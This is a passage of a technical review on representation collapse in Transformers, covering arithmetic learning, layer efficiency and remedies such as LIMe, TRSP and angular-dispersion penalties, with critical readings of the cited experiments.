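The successful model stores intermediate results in the hidden states of earlier tokens. To produce $c_2$, it needs the products $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus the carry from the lower columns. At each of these earlier tokens, first-layer heads each attend to a pair of digits and add the result to that token's hidden state. At $b_2$, for example, one head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$ and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$. When the model predicts $c_2$, second-layer heads attend to $b_2$ and the other tokens that hold the required pairs.

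With standard training, the model learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ almost at once and $c_2$ later, but never $c_3$ to $c_6$. These digits kept producing gradients, yet their loss stopped falling. To supply the missing links, Bai and colleagues attached a linear predictor to each of two second-layer heads and added its squared error on the running sum to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean of } (\text{predicted sum} - \hat c_k)^2$$

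The two-layer model then reached 99% without any written-out steps. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, but standard training fails to find a solution. The result is weaker evidence about what blocks standard training, because the extra loss gives the model the intermediate answer for every digit, and a hint that strong might also overcome other obstacles, including collapse.

Bai and colleagues plotted hidden states along their three strongest directions. In the successful model, the ten digits lay at the corners of a pentagonal prism, while the failing model showed no obvious pattern. These plots do not show how many other directions are in use, and Bai and colleagues did not measure entropy, rank or singular values, so the study neither supports nor contradicts the collapse hypothesis.

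In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes that multiplication itself requires long-range links. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network correctly multiplied all tested numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Multiplication thus has a purely local solution if the network can repeat its steps as often as needed. Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a GPT-type model, which has a fixed number of layers and reads the digits as a sequence.

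### Solutions without a regulariser

Changes to the training data can also be enough. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on 300,000 multiplication problems, many of them with short numbers. They tested padding all numbers with zeros to equal length and writing the product with its units digit first. Accuracy on five-digit problems was 1% with neither change, 59% with padding alone, 2% with reversed products alone and 100% with both.

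Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar interaction in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*. More layers, reversed products and a larger share of easy examples each gave at most 1.6% accuracy on five-digit problems, but all three together gave 99.9%. In both studies, as with Seq-VCR and pause tokens, combining the changes raised accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate gains. A remedy may therefore score zero on its own only because another obstacle remains. Neither study used a regulariser or pause tokens, so the task does not require them. The studies also did not measure entropy, so their models might still have had varied hidden states.

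*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) comes closer to testing the role of pause tokens. Satariyan and colleagues trained six-layer models from scratch on four-digit problems. Three runs with a space token between digits reached 89%, 80% and 78%, while a single run without spaces reached 1%. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so the spaces give it a separate position to prepare each answer digit.

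Satariyan and colleagues showed that the model stores carries in these free positions. They replaced the hidden state at one of them with the state from another problem with a different carry and usually the same column total. For one middle digit, swapping that single vector after the fifth of six blocks changed the answer to match the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. They have not yet tested whether spaces help because of the free positions, the additional computation or the regular alignment of the digits.

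Their plots also suggest that success at arithmetic could cause variety in the hidden states, rather than result from it. At each position before an answer digit, the hidden states of different problems lie on a ring, and the carry determines the angle. Problems without carries fill a short arc, while problems with many different carries fill nearly the whole ring. A model that computes carries must therefore have some spread that a model that does not compute them lacks. However, this spread is between problems, and the plots do not show how it would affect entropy within one problem.

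### Arithmetic tasks where entropy falls

In some arithmetic tasks, entropy drops before the model succeeds. Modular addition means finding the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number, so 50 + 60 gives 13 when the divisor is 97. Small networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied one-layer Transformers on arithmetic tasks. They measured the entropy of the centred hidden states across examples and divided it by the logarithm of the width. In all ten runs, this value fell below about 0.61 before the model solved new examples, on average 1,020 steps earlier. When they prevented the fall by mixing representations, the model generalised about 5,000 steps later than in normal training. When they also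 kept the size of the weights on its normal course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps.

Mixing representations may also harm learning in other ways, so the delay is not conclusive evidence that the fall in entropy helps. Networks without attention also showed the fall but failed to generalise, so it was not sufficient. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), which tracks weights instead of hidden states, reports that the effective rank of a small network's weight matrix rose until the network generalised and fell only afterwards.

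Unlike five-digit multiplication, these tasks have few possible inputs and a compact solution. They are still counterexamples to a general rule that arithmetic improves when entropy rises.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The missing measurement is the entropy of a model that succeeds through the running-sum loss. Bai and colleagues' two-layer model has hardly any middle layers, so a 12-layer model would be a better subject if the extra loss also works there. A standard model with the same design and data would be the control. The entropy should be measured at every layer and at checkpoints throughout training, once with all tokens and once with the first token's vector removed and the others scaled to equal length.

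| Result in the model with the running-sum loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Entropy stays as low as in the failing control | Collapse is not what prevents learning |
| Entropy rises before the loss on the middle digits falls | Collapse may be an obstacle that the extra loss removes |
| Entropy rises only as or after the model learns the middle digits | Variety is probably a result of computing the carries |

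If entropy rises first, that timing alone does not establish a cause, so another run would have to keep entropy low while retaining the running-sum loss.

Bai and colleagues' linear map could also show whether the hidden states of Arefin and colleagues' models contain the running sums. The most informative case is the GPT-2 Small with Seq-VCR but no pause tokens, which had higher entropy but solved no five-digit problems. If its hidden states lack the running sums for the middle digits, the regulariser made them more varied without adding the information the task needs. If the sums are there, the model fails at turning them into the right digits, and the pause tokens must help with that step.

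## Whether collapsed layers waste model capacity

Every layer of a model adds to the cost of training and running it. If a collapsed layer does no useful work, the money spent on it is wasted even when the model predicts well. Several researchers have treated low rank or low entropy as a sign of such waste, and some have built smaller models to test the idea.

### A testable definition

A model wastes capacity if a smaller model trained with the same amount of compute predicts equally well. The smaller model may have fewer layers, narrower layers, or layers that share one set of weights.

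Two models can use equal resources in several senses, so *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends stating the stored parameters, the amount of training and the computation at inference (when the model is in use) separately. For example, a model with half the layers, trained for twice as many steps, stores about half as many parameters, needs half the computation per token at inference and takes the same computation to train, but it has seen twice as much text.

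Removing a layer from a trained model is a quicker test than training a model without it, but the two can give different results. Removal may hurt performance only because later layers were trained to use that layer's output, and a model trained without the layer might perform well. Even if removal does no harm, the model may still have needed the layer during training.

Low entropy cannot replace these tests, because a single first token with a large norm can produce it. The hidden states also contain everything that earlier layers have added, so their entropy is a poor measure of what any single layer does.

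Liu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, the hidden states of about 99.6% of tokens kept rotating through the middle layers, by roughly 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. The layers where the first token dominates the entropy therefore still change the hidden states of nearly all other tokens, although this does not prove that the changes are useful.

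### Removing layers

Sanyal and colleagues call a layer lazy if the attention matrices of all its heads are close to rank one. They found that 22 of the last 24 layers were lazy in GPT-2 XL, and 3 of the last 12 in GPT-2 Medium. Many of these matrices had nearly all their weight in a single column, the pattern of an attention sink. The study did not analyse the lazy layers' feedforward blocks, which hold two thirds of each layer's weights.

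The researchers tested whether lazy layers had learned anything reusable by initializing new four-layer models with groups of four layers from a trained 12-layer GPT-2 Small. After 100,000 steps, the losses were 3.19 for layers 5–8, 3.22 for layers 1–4, 3.23 for the lazy layers 9–12 and 3.25 for random weights. The researchers conclude that lazy layers hold little transferable knowledge. But the lazy layers' loss was only 0.01 higher than that of layers 1–4, which had a high rank, and 0.02 lower than that of random weights.

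Their training recipe, Inheritune, builds a smaller model in three steps:

1. Train the full model.
2. Copy its first half of layers, along with its embedding table and unembedding matrix, into a new model and train that.
3. If the new model's loss is still higher than the full model's, add the next two layers and train again.

The table compares the recipe with other ways of training a model of the same reduced size. Each cell gives the validation loss, then the total training compute in millions of layer-steps (one layer trained for one step). The totals include every model the recipe has to train along the way.

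| Recipe | GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers cut to 16 | GPT-2 Large, 36 cut to 18 | GPT-2 XL, 48 cut to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 100,000 steps | 2.81 (2.4) | 2.85 (3.6) | 2.65 (4.8) |
| Small model from scratch, 100,000 steps | 2.86 (1.6) | 2.97 (1.8) | 2.69 (2.4) |
| Small model from scratch, 200,000 steps | 2.83 (3.2) | 2.84 (3.6) | 2.62 (4.8) |
| Stacking | 2.84 (2.4) | 2.87 (2.7) | 2.65 (3.6) |
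| Inheritune | 2.81 (6.6) | 2.80 (5.4) | 2.64 (7.2) |

Models trained with Inheritune matched or beat the full model with half to two thirds as many layers. Training them took 1.5 to 2.75 times as much compute, because Inheritune starts from a trained full model. The smaller models save compute only when they are in use.

Models trained from scratch give better evidence that collapsed layers waste capacity. At the two larger sizes, a model with half the layers and twice the training steps used as much compute as the full model and reached a slightly lower loss. Stacking trains a model half as deep as the target, duplicates its layers to reach full depth, and continues training. At the XL size, it matched the full model with three quarters of the compute. At the Medium size, however, the smaller model remained worse than the full one even after more training.

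The GPT-2 Large result deserves some suspicion. The full model has 770 million parameters but a higher loss than GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. The larger model was probably undertrained or poorly tuned, which would make it easy to beat.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute Inheritune's success to a reduction in attention collapse. Only 2 of the last 12 layers in their 24-layer XL model were lazy. But this model differs from the 48-layer original in depth as well as training, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. In a 16-layer model, copying only the feedforward weights helped about as much as copying only the attention weights (a loss of 2.85 versus 2.84), and copying both gave 2.80.

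Starting from trained layers also helps when the layers are not selected by rank. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that growing a shallower model into a deeper one partway through training took about 20% less compute to reach the same loss.

On a second dataset, Inheritune's 16-layer models scored about 0.3 percentage points above the full models on average across five standard tests. The whole gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. On the other four tests combined, the 16-layer models scored slightly lower than the full models.

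### Adding layers, and trading width for depth

To test what added layers contribute, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained Pre-Norm models of equal width and different depth. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers | Perplexity |
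|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The 10% threshold is very coarse. A perplexity of 13.47 is a loss of 2.60 nats, so replacing a layer could raise the loss by up to 0.26 nats and the layer would still count as ineffective. Going from 12 to 32 layers lowered the loss by only 0.018 nats in total. The count of "other layers" therefore cannot show which ones a developer could drop. The perplexities are more informative, since they show that using 2.6 times as many parameters reduced the loss very little.

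The parameters in collapsed layers might have been more useful elsewhere. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made models deeper by narrowing their layers, keeping the total at about 400 million parameters. In standard Pre-Norm models, going from 16 wide layers to 32 narrower ones raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. The same change lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 in models with hyper-connections, which use several parallel residual streams and learned mixing between them. It also lowered the loss, from 2.751 to 2.718, in models where each layer could draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers. Extra depth is a poor use of parameters in the standard design, but other designs can benefit from it.

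### Narrowing the middle layers

*Variable-Width Transformers* (June 2026) tests whether the middle of the network needs as many dimensions as the ends. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues compared four shapes at 500 million parameters. A narrow middle did best, although they had expected a wide one to. In their final design, layer width shrinks steadily to 30% of normal three quarters of the way through the network, then grows again. The residual stream keeps its full width throughout, and a narrow layer reads and writes only some of its dimensions, leaving the others unchanged.

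The models have the same number of parameters as constant-width ones, so narrowing the middle layers leaves more parameters for the outer layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the narrowest layer has 480 dimensions, while the first and last layers have roughly twice the constant-width model's 1,600.

| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrow middle | Training compute | Average width |
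|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −3.2% | −10.0% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −3.7% | −11.0% |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −2.6% | −10.5% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −2.5% | −10.9% |

Varying the width between layers while keeping the total parameter count fixed lowers the average width, because a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width. Two layers of width 2,200 and 529 have as many parameters as two of width 1,600, but their average width is 1,365. The lower average also reduces the memory needed to store keys and values during text generation.

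The lower loss matters more than the 2.5% saving in compute at equal size. From curves fitted to all four sizes, the researchers estimate that a narrow-middle model would match the 2-billion-parameter baseline's loss of 2.751 with 22% less training compute, a difference that meets the definition of waste. They searched for the narrowing settings at the three smaller sizes, so the 2-billion-parameter result is a fair test of those settings. The saving is theoretical for now, because existing software is optimised for layers of equal width.

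The experiment does not show that the middle layers waste their parameters because they have collapsed. Wu and colleagues report that normalised matrix entropy drops to nearly zero in the middle of the constant-width model and stays higher in the narrow-middle one. They computed it on 252,986 tokens of Wikipedia text, using Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' formula. They describe no step that leaves out the first token or rescales the rows, so a few very long token vectors could account for the low entropy. If one token in every 4,096 were 1,000 times as long as the others, the normalised entropy of a 1,600-dimensional layer would be below 0.01, even if the other tokens used every direction equally.

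The higher entropy of the narrow-middle model is also hard to interpret. The measurement covers the whole residual stream, including the dimensions that the narrow layers do not touch. At the narrowest layer, most of the measured values are copies from earlier layers, so the entropy could stay high because of what those earlier layers wrote, whatever the narrow layers do.

Their measurements inside the feedforward blocks avoid part of this problem. They counted how often each hidden unit's activation exceeded 0.1 in absolute value across all tokens, so a single extreme token hardly affects the result. The narrow-middle model spread its activity more evenly over the units. This is consistent with the model using its parameters better, but they did not test whether more even use lowers the loss.

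### Counting stored facts

A more direct approach is to measure how much a model can store. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) trained small GPT-2-style models to memorise random facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France), but the object is drawn at random, so the model can't infer it from a rule. For each depth from 1 to 16 layers, they searched for the largest set of facts that a model of width 8 could learn perfectly in 40,000 training steps, with all the facts used at every step.

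The number of facts rose from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen, a 6.6-fold increase for 16 times as many layers. Statistical tests rejected proportional growth. A logarithmic curve and a power law with exponent 0.65 both fitted the data, but at 32 layers the logarithmic curve predicts about 5,300 facts and the power law about 8,300.

Whether this is waste depends on which parameters are counted. Each entity has its own row in the embedding table, so a larger set of facts brings a larger table. A larger set also gives each fact more possible objects, and with $n$ entities, a random fact carries $\log_2 n$ bits. The values in the last two columns below are calculated from the study's results using its formulas for information and parameters.

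| Layers | Facts stored | Facts per layer | Bits per parameter, without embeddings | Bits per parameter, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 730 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 790 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 640 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 411 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 303 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

When the embeddings are excluded, each parameter in the 16-layer model stores a little over half as much information as in the one-layer model. Including them keeps storage close to two bits per parameter at every depth, so the growth of the embedding table hides most of the decline in what each layer adds.

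The limit on training steps may also have held the deeper models back. One-layer models typically needed 51% of the allowed steps to learn their largest set, while deeper ones needed 77–91%. Basareh and colleagues expect that more training could raise the deeper models' capacity.

In their experiments on width, the width needed for $N$ facts grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$ when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. With a wider search over training settings, it grew only with the logarithm of $N$. A capacity measured with poor settings is therefore a lower bound, and it can be far below the true capacity.

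A single layer can store random facts, so this task does not test the main advantage of depth, that later layers can build on the results of earlier ones. The experiment also did not link the lower return per layer to collapsed hidden states.

### What the later layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs that large models build on earlier results in this way. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's output changed.

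Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but harmed the prediction of the current token about as much. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens barely changed the predictions at later tokens. The second half of the network seems to refine the current prediction in many small, largely independent steps, without preparing results for later tokens to use.

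Two other tests support this interpretation. Harder maths problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not make the models rely more on their later layers. Linear maps fitted from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B model worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model appears to spread a similar computation over more layers.

Csordás and colleagues call it wasteful to spend half of a model on refining probabilities when most applications need only the top few candidates. However, those layers help reduce the training loss, which depends on how accurate the probabilities are. In their comparison of 132 open models, deeper models generally did better, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of size.

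Small changes made by individual layers can also add up. Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on depth shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If this holds, halving the depth doubles that part, and each extra layer lowers the loss by less than the one before but still lowers it.

### Hard inputs, large models and longer training

A layer that does little on average may still matter for rare or difficult inputs. Csordás and colleagues allowed for this by recording the largest effect over all tokens and prompts instead of the mean, but they used ten problems, which can hardly cover rare cases. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and showed that the effect also depends on the kind of test.

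When the models only had to rate given answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, removing a layer did serious harm only near the start of the network. When they had to write their own answers, many middle and late layers mattered too. Removing single layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, cut GSM8K accuracy sharply, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is at the end of this 36-layer model, so removing it may hurt accuracy only because the unembedding matrix then receives vectors in an unfamiliar form. The other layers are better evidence that a layer can be important even if removing it does little harm to a multiple-choice score. The experiment removed layers from trained models, so it does not show what a smaller model could learn from the start.

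Evidence on whether models use more layers for harder inputs is mixed. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories with questions that required combining 2 to 10 relationships. In the largest models they tested, such as Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues examined only the token that gave the answer, whereas Csordás and colleagues averaged over whole answers, which could hide a difference at the few tokens that need the most computation.

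Because small and large models differ in this way, the GPT-2 results may not apply to every model. Sanyal and colleagues found that about half of the attention heads in Llama 3 8B were close to rank one, but these heads were scattered over many layers, and there may be no layer whose heads have all collapsed. Removing whole layers would then also remove working heads. Other findings suggest that the waste does not disappear with size. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters used a similar share of their layers effectively. Narrowing the middle layers also remained advantageous in dense models of up to 2 billion parameters, the largest tested.

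The length of training is the hardest factor to rule out. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examined two models that apply the same layers repeatedly and found that the extra passes contributed almost nothing. Both models had trained for far less than is now standard, so they may not yet have learned to use those passes. The paper proposes repeating the measurement at checkpoints throughout a longer run. If the extra passes contributed more as training continued, the original result would be due to short training rather than a limit of the design.

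The same approach would work for comparing full-depth and half-depth GPT-2 models. Each pair has been compared at only one level of training compute, equal for both models. Repeating the comparison with two, four and eight times as much compute would show whether the deeper model eventually overtakes the shallower one.

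## How to choose and test a remedy

A remedy for collapse has to act on whatever lowered the rank, and some low readings need no change to the model at all.

| Cause | Sign | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| A few very long token vectors | the rank rises sharply once every row has unit length | a corrected measurement |
| Block outputs too strong for the depth | tokens become alike with depth before training starts | smaller outputs, scaled by about $1/\sqrt{L}$ |
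| Post-Norm at a high learning rate | token similarity and loss jump together | a lower rate, or KiteNorm's small branch scale |
| Weak skip connections | tokens are alike and attention is nearly uniform | skip connections at close to full strength |
| A burst of high learning rate | the rank falls within a few steps | the checkpoint from before the burst |
| Rare tokens drifting together | their embeddings point the same way | larger batches, or a penalty that spreads them |

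Hofmann and Mäder show why a remedy must match the collapse it is meant to fix. In their networks with weakened skip connections, loss terms that rewarded a higher rank failed, but not because they were too weak, since the stronger kind had a gradient about 9% as large as that of the prediction loss. To separate the tokens, attention must stop averaging them, so the query and key weights have to change. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the prediction loss's gradient on these weights was below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03–0.05 in healthy networks. In 12-block networks, the added term's gradient on the attention weights was 0.34 in the first block but 0.0006 in the last, near where the collapse was completed.

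Setting the skip connections back to full strength raised the query and key gradients about ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. Smaller increases often failed. Although the collapse had begun at a skip strength of 0.02–0.03, raising the strength to 0.1 restored rank in only 7 of 18 networks, while raising it to 0.3 restored rank in 16 of 18. At 0.3, eight of the ten 24-block networks recovered when the repair was immediate, but none did when it came after 500 or more further steps in the collapsed state.

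By contrast, rank collapse caused by a burst of high learning rate can reverse without treatment. It did so in all eight networks when Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the rate by 16 for 200 steps. The networks' loss still ended 0.86–1.04 nats above that of undisturbed copies, whereas going back to the checkpoint from before the burst would have lost 200 steps of training.

The three remedies below act during training. Their designers present all of them as answers to collapse, but they change different vectors.

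### Routing earlier keys and values into later layers

A standard attention head can use an earlier layer's result only if the residual stream still carries it. Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, argue that squeezing everything through one vector of fixed width pushes tokens together in deep layers. Their method, Layer-Integrated Memory (LIMe), lets each head draw on the keys and values of all earlier layers:

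1. The layer computes its keys and values as usual and adds them to a store that already holds those of the earlier layers.
2. For each of its heads, it forms a weighted sum of all the stored keys, and a sum of the stored values with the same weights.
3. It compares its own queries with the mixed keys and averages the mixed values.

For head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the mixed keys are

$$\tilde K_{\ell,h} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\; \sum_{h'} R^{(\ell)}_{\ell',h',h}\; K_{\ell',h'}$$

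The router $R$ consists of learned weights that are the same for every token and text. At the start of training, each head uses its own current keys and values at full weight, plus small random amounts of those from earlier layers. In a 16-layer model with 32 key-value heads per layer, the routers add 138,240 weights to the model's 1.18 billion. Memory use hardly grows, because models already keep these keys and values. *Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (2026) lets each head attend to earlier layers' keys and values, so that the mixture depends on the text. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried a text-dependent router, but in early experiments it needed more computing resources and gave slightly worse predictions.

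With full attention at 1 billion parameters, LIMe needed 15.3% fewer arithmetic operations than a Llama-style model to reach the same loss, and its perplexity was 1.15% lower (0.012 nats). With grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head, the figures were 8.9% and 0.91%. The router slows each training step by about 10% with full attention and 1% with grouped-query attention. By these figures, training time falls by about 8% in both cases.

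In the grouped-query models, the average score on seven tests rose from 50.3% to 54.2%. Two yes-or-no tests account for more than four fifths of this gain, and on both tests the baseline scored below the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate comparison at 360 million parameters, the average over nine tests rose from 44.2% to 45.1%.

The largest gain comes from much smaller models, with four layers and a width of 32, which evaluated arithmetic expressions in written steps. With four operands, LIMe and the baseline did about equally well, but with six, LIMe scored 71.6% and the baseline 41.3%. This result does not show what LIMe does for arithmetic at 1 billion parameters.

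LIMe made the value vectors more varied, but not the hidden states. On web text, the average matrix entropy of the value vectors across layers rose from 4.90 to 5.02 in one comparison, while the hidden states showed no significant difference. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell apart the tokens "is", "are", "was" and "were". Using LIMe's value vectors from later layers, the classifiers were almost always right, far more often than with the baseline, but using the hidden states they sometimes did worse. LIMe seems to let heads bypass the residual stream rather than make the stream more varied, so the entropy of the hidden states is a poor measure of whether it works.

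Variants of the router narrow down what helps. The table gives perplexities for models with 150 million parameters.

| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 16.46 |
| All earlier layers, all heads | 15.93 |
| Mainly the first four layers | 15.96 |
| Only the last four layers | 16.17 |
| All earlier layers, but each head only from the same head position | 16.99 |

Mixing across heads is essential, and the first few layers supply nearly all of the benefit. In 128-layer models, a router limited to the first seven layers and the current one lowered perplexity from 23.73 to 20.55 and increased step time by 2%. The full router lowered perplexity only to 20.72 and increased step time by 15%.

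### A side path from near to distant tokens

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, describe two opposite failures. Tokens can become too alike, because attention averages too broadly or nearly all tokens attend to the same one. They can also stay distinct but take in too little of their context, for example when each token attends only to a short window of neighbours.

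To put both failures on one scale, they describe a layer by a matrix $M$, with one row and one column per token, that turns the input tokens $X$ into $MX$. They divide the singular values of $M$ by the largest, so that $\sigma_1 = 1$. The sum of their squares is then the stable rank, which they call effective rank. The spectral gap $\gamma = 1 - \sigma_2$ measures how strongly the layer mixes tokens. Since $\sigma_2 = 1 - \gamma$, splitting off the first two terms of the sum gives

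$$R = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 = 1 + (1-\gamma)^2 + \sum_{i \ge 3} \sigma_i^2$$

In this identity, a larger gap shrinks only the second term, which is at most 1. The real trade-off comes from the ordering of the singular values. None of the later ones can exceed $\sigma_2$, so for $n$ tokens

$$R \;\le\; 1 + (n-1)(1-\gamma)^2$$

For 100 tokens, the stable rank can be as high as 100 when the gap is 0, about 26 when it is 0.5 and only 2 when it is 0.9. A layer that copies every token unchanged has a gap of 0 and a rank of 100, and one that gives every token the same average has a gap of 1 and a rank of 1. An attention matrix in which all tokens attend only to the first token also has a gap of 1, so it counts as perfect mixing by this measure, although models seem to use such attention sinks to switch mixing off.

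Their remedy, the Topologically Regularized Side-Path (TRSP), adds a fixed moving average of the token vectors to each attention layer:

$$X_\text{out} = X + \text{Attn}(X) + g\,\text{triBox}_b(X)$$

The function triBox averages each token with the $b-1$ tokens before it, then repeats this on the result. With $b = 2$, each output is a quarter of the token's own vector plus half of the previous token's and a quarter of the one before that. The window $b$ is 1 in the first layer and doubles with every layer, so early layers mix neighbours and late ones reach thousands of tokens back. The gate $g$ has about 50 learned parameters and depends only on the ratio of the window to the text length $T$.

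Tao and colleagues trained models with 109 million parameters from scratch on texts of about 1,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Their test, adapted from the NoLiMa benchmark, requires the model to find a fact in a long text when the fact is worded differently from the question.

| Accuracy (%) by length of test text | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 99.2 | 80.4 | 23.8 |
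| Gated attention | 98.4 | 79.3 | 33.6 |
| Differential Transformer, which subtracts two attention patterns | 100.0 | 90.2 | 53.9 |
| TRSP | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.2 |

TRSP's lead at 8,000 tokens is large, but the task is narrow because Tao and colleagues inserted the linking facts into the texts and drew training and test questions from the same templates. The models were also tested at token positions beyond those used in training. A moving average does not use the position encoding, so TRSP might help for that reason alone. Comparing it with a baseline that uses a method for extending position encodings would test this.

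TRSP's gains in a pretrained model were small. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the long-text benchmark RULER at 4,000 tokens and tested it at 32,000. The fine-tuned model scored 60.4% with TRSP and 57.5% without it, while the original model scored 59.6%. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the model scored 37.8% on MMLU with TRSP and 36.0% without it.

TRSP and ordinary fine-tuning both did best at the lowest of three learning rates, so an even lower rate might have improved either. TRSP scored 37.8%, 32.1% and 33.6% from the lowest rate to the highest. The 1.5-point rise between the last two rates is almost as large as TRSP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning, so that lead is hard to trust without repeated runs.

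The ablations, also scored on MMLU, show that the design is delicate:

| Version of the side path | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 37.8% |
| Every window size in every layer | 38.7% |
| Window as long as the text in every layer | 34.8% |
| One averaging step instead of two | 31.9% |
| Constant instead of the gate | 21.2% |

The last three versions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with no side path, and the last scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

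TRSP raised the stable rank of the hidden states, averaged over layers and datasets, from 1.36 to 1.93. Without TRSP, the average cosine similarity was only 0.22, so the token vectors were not close to parallel, and a few long vectors probably caused much of the low rank. A change in their relative length could account for the rise in stable rank. In the models trained from scratch, however, the cosine similarity of the standard Transformer approached 1 as texts grew longer. Those tokens did become alike, because one long vector cannot cause that.

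The theory adds little support. Tao and colleagues prove that, for long texts in which all tokens attend only to the first, the stable rank of $M$ is at least $1 + g^2E$, where $E$ is 1 for a window of 1 and 0.375 for a window of 2. This bound is below 2 because $g$ is below 1, but the skip connection and the attention sink together give a stable rank of about 2 without any side path. The proof also keeps $g$ constant, but the gate contains the factor $(b/T)^\phi$ with $\phi > 0$, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

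### A penalty that spreads vectors apart in angle

Spreading many vectors evenly over a high-dimensional sphere is hard, but on a circle it only requires spacing them equally. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a penalty for translation models. The penalty projects all vectors onto a randomly chosen circle, measures how far their angles are from the nearest evenly spaced arrangement, and averages the result over such circles. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

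The experiments used models trained on 34 million English–German sentence pairs, with the penalty applied either to the decoder's final hidden states or to the target-word embeddings, which the model also uses to score candidate words. For the embeddings, only words from the rarer half of the vocabulary were sampled. The table gives BLEU scores for the larger of two model sizes.

| Penalty on | English–German 2018 | English–German 2019 | German–English 2018 | German–English 2019 |
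|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.9 | 31.7 | 43.0 | 39.3 |
| Final hidden states | 41.6 | 31.7 | 42.5 | 39.0 |
| Embeddings | 42.6 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 39.2 |

Spreading the embeddings improved translation into German by 0.7–0.9 points but barely improved translation into English. The gain comes largely from rare words. When translating into German, the baseline almost never correctly translated words seen fewer than 100 times, and the penalised model did clearly better on them. This is consistent with the proposal by Kulkarni and colleagues that drift in the rows of rare tokens is a cause of low-rank unembedding matrices.

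The final hidden states showed no clear collapse to begin with, and spreading them out mostly lowered the scores. Spreading out the embeddings improved translation, even though it made the final hidden states less varied. Making one set of vectors more varied can therefore make another less varied, and a remedy should target the vectors whose similarity causes errors.

One type of translation model outputs a vector and learns to point it at the embedding of the correct word. If the embeddings are trained too, the loss is lowest when all vectors are identical. The model collapsed completely in this setup, with a BLEU score of 0. Adding the penalty raised the score to 33.2, but freezing random embeddings instead gave 33.9. Frozen embeddings from an ordinary model trained with the penalty did best, at 36.6.

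### A test protocol

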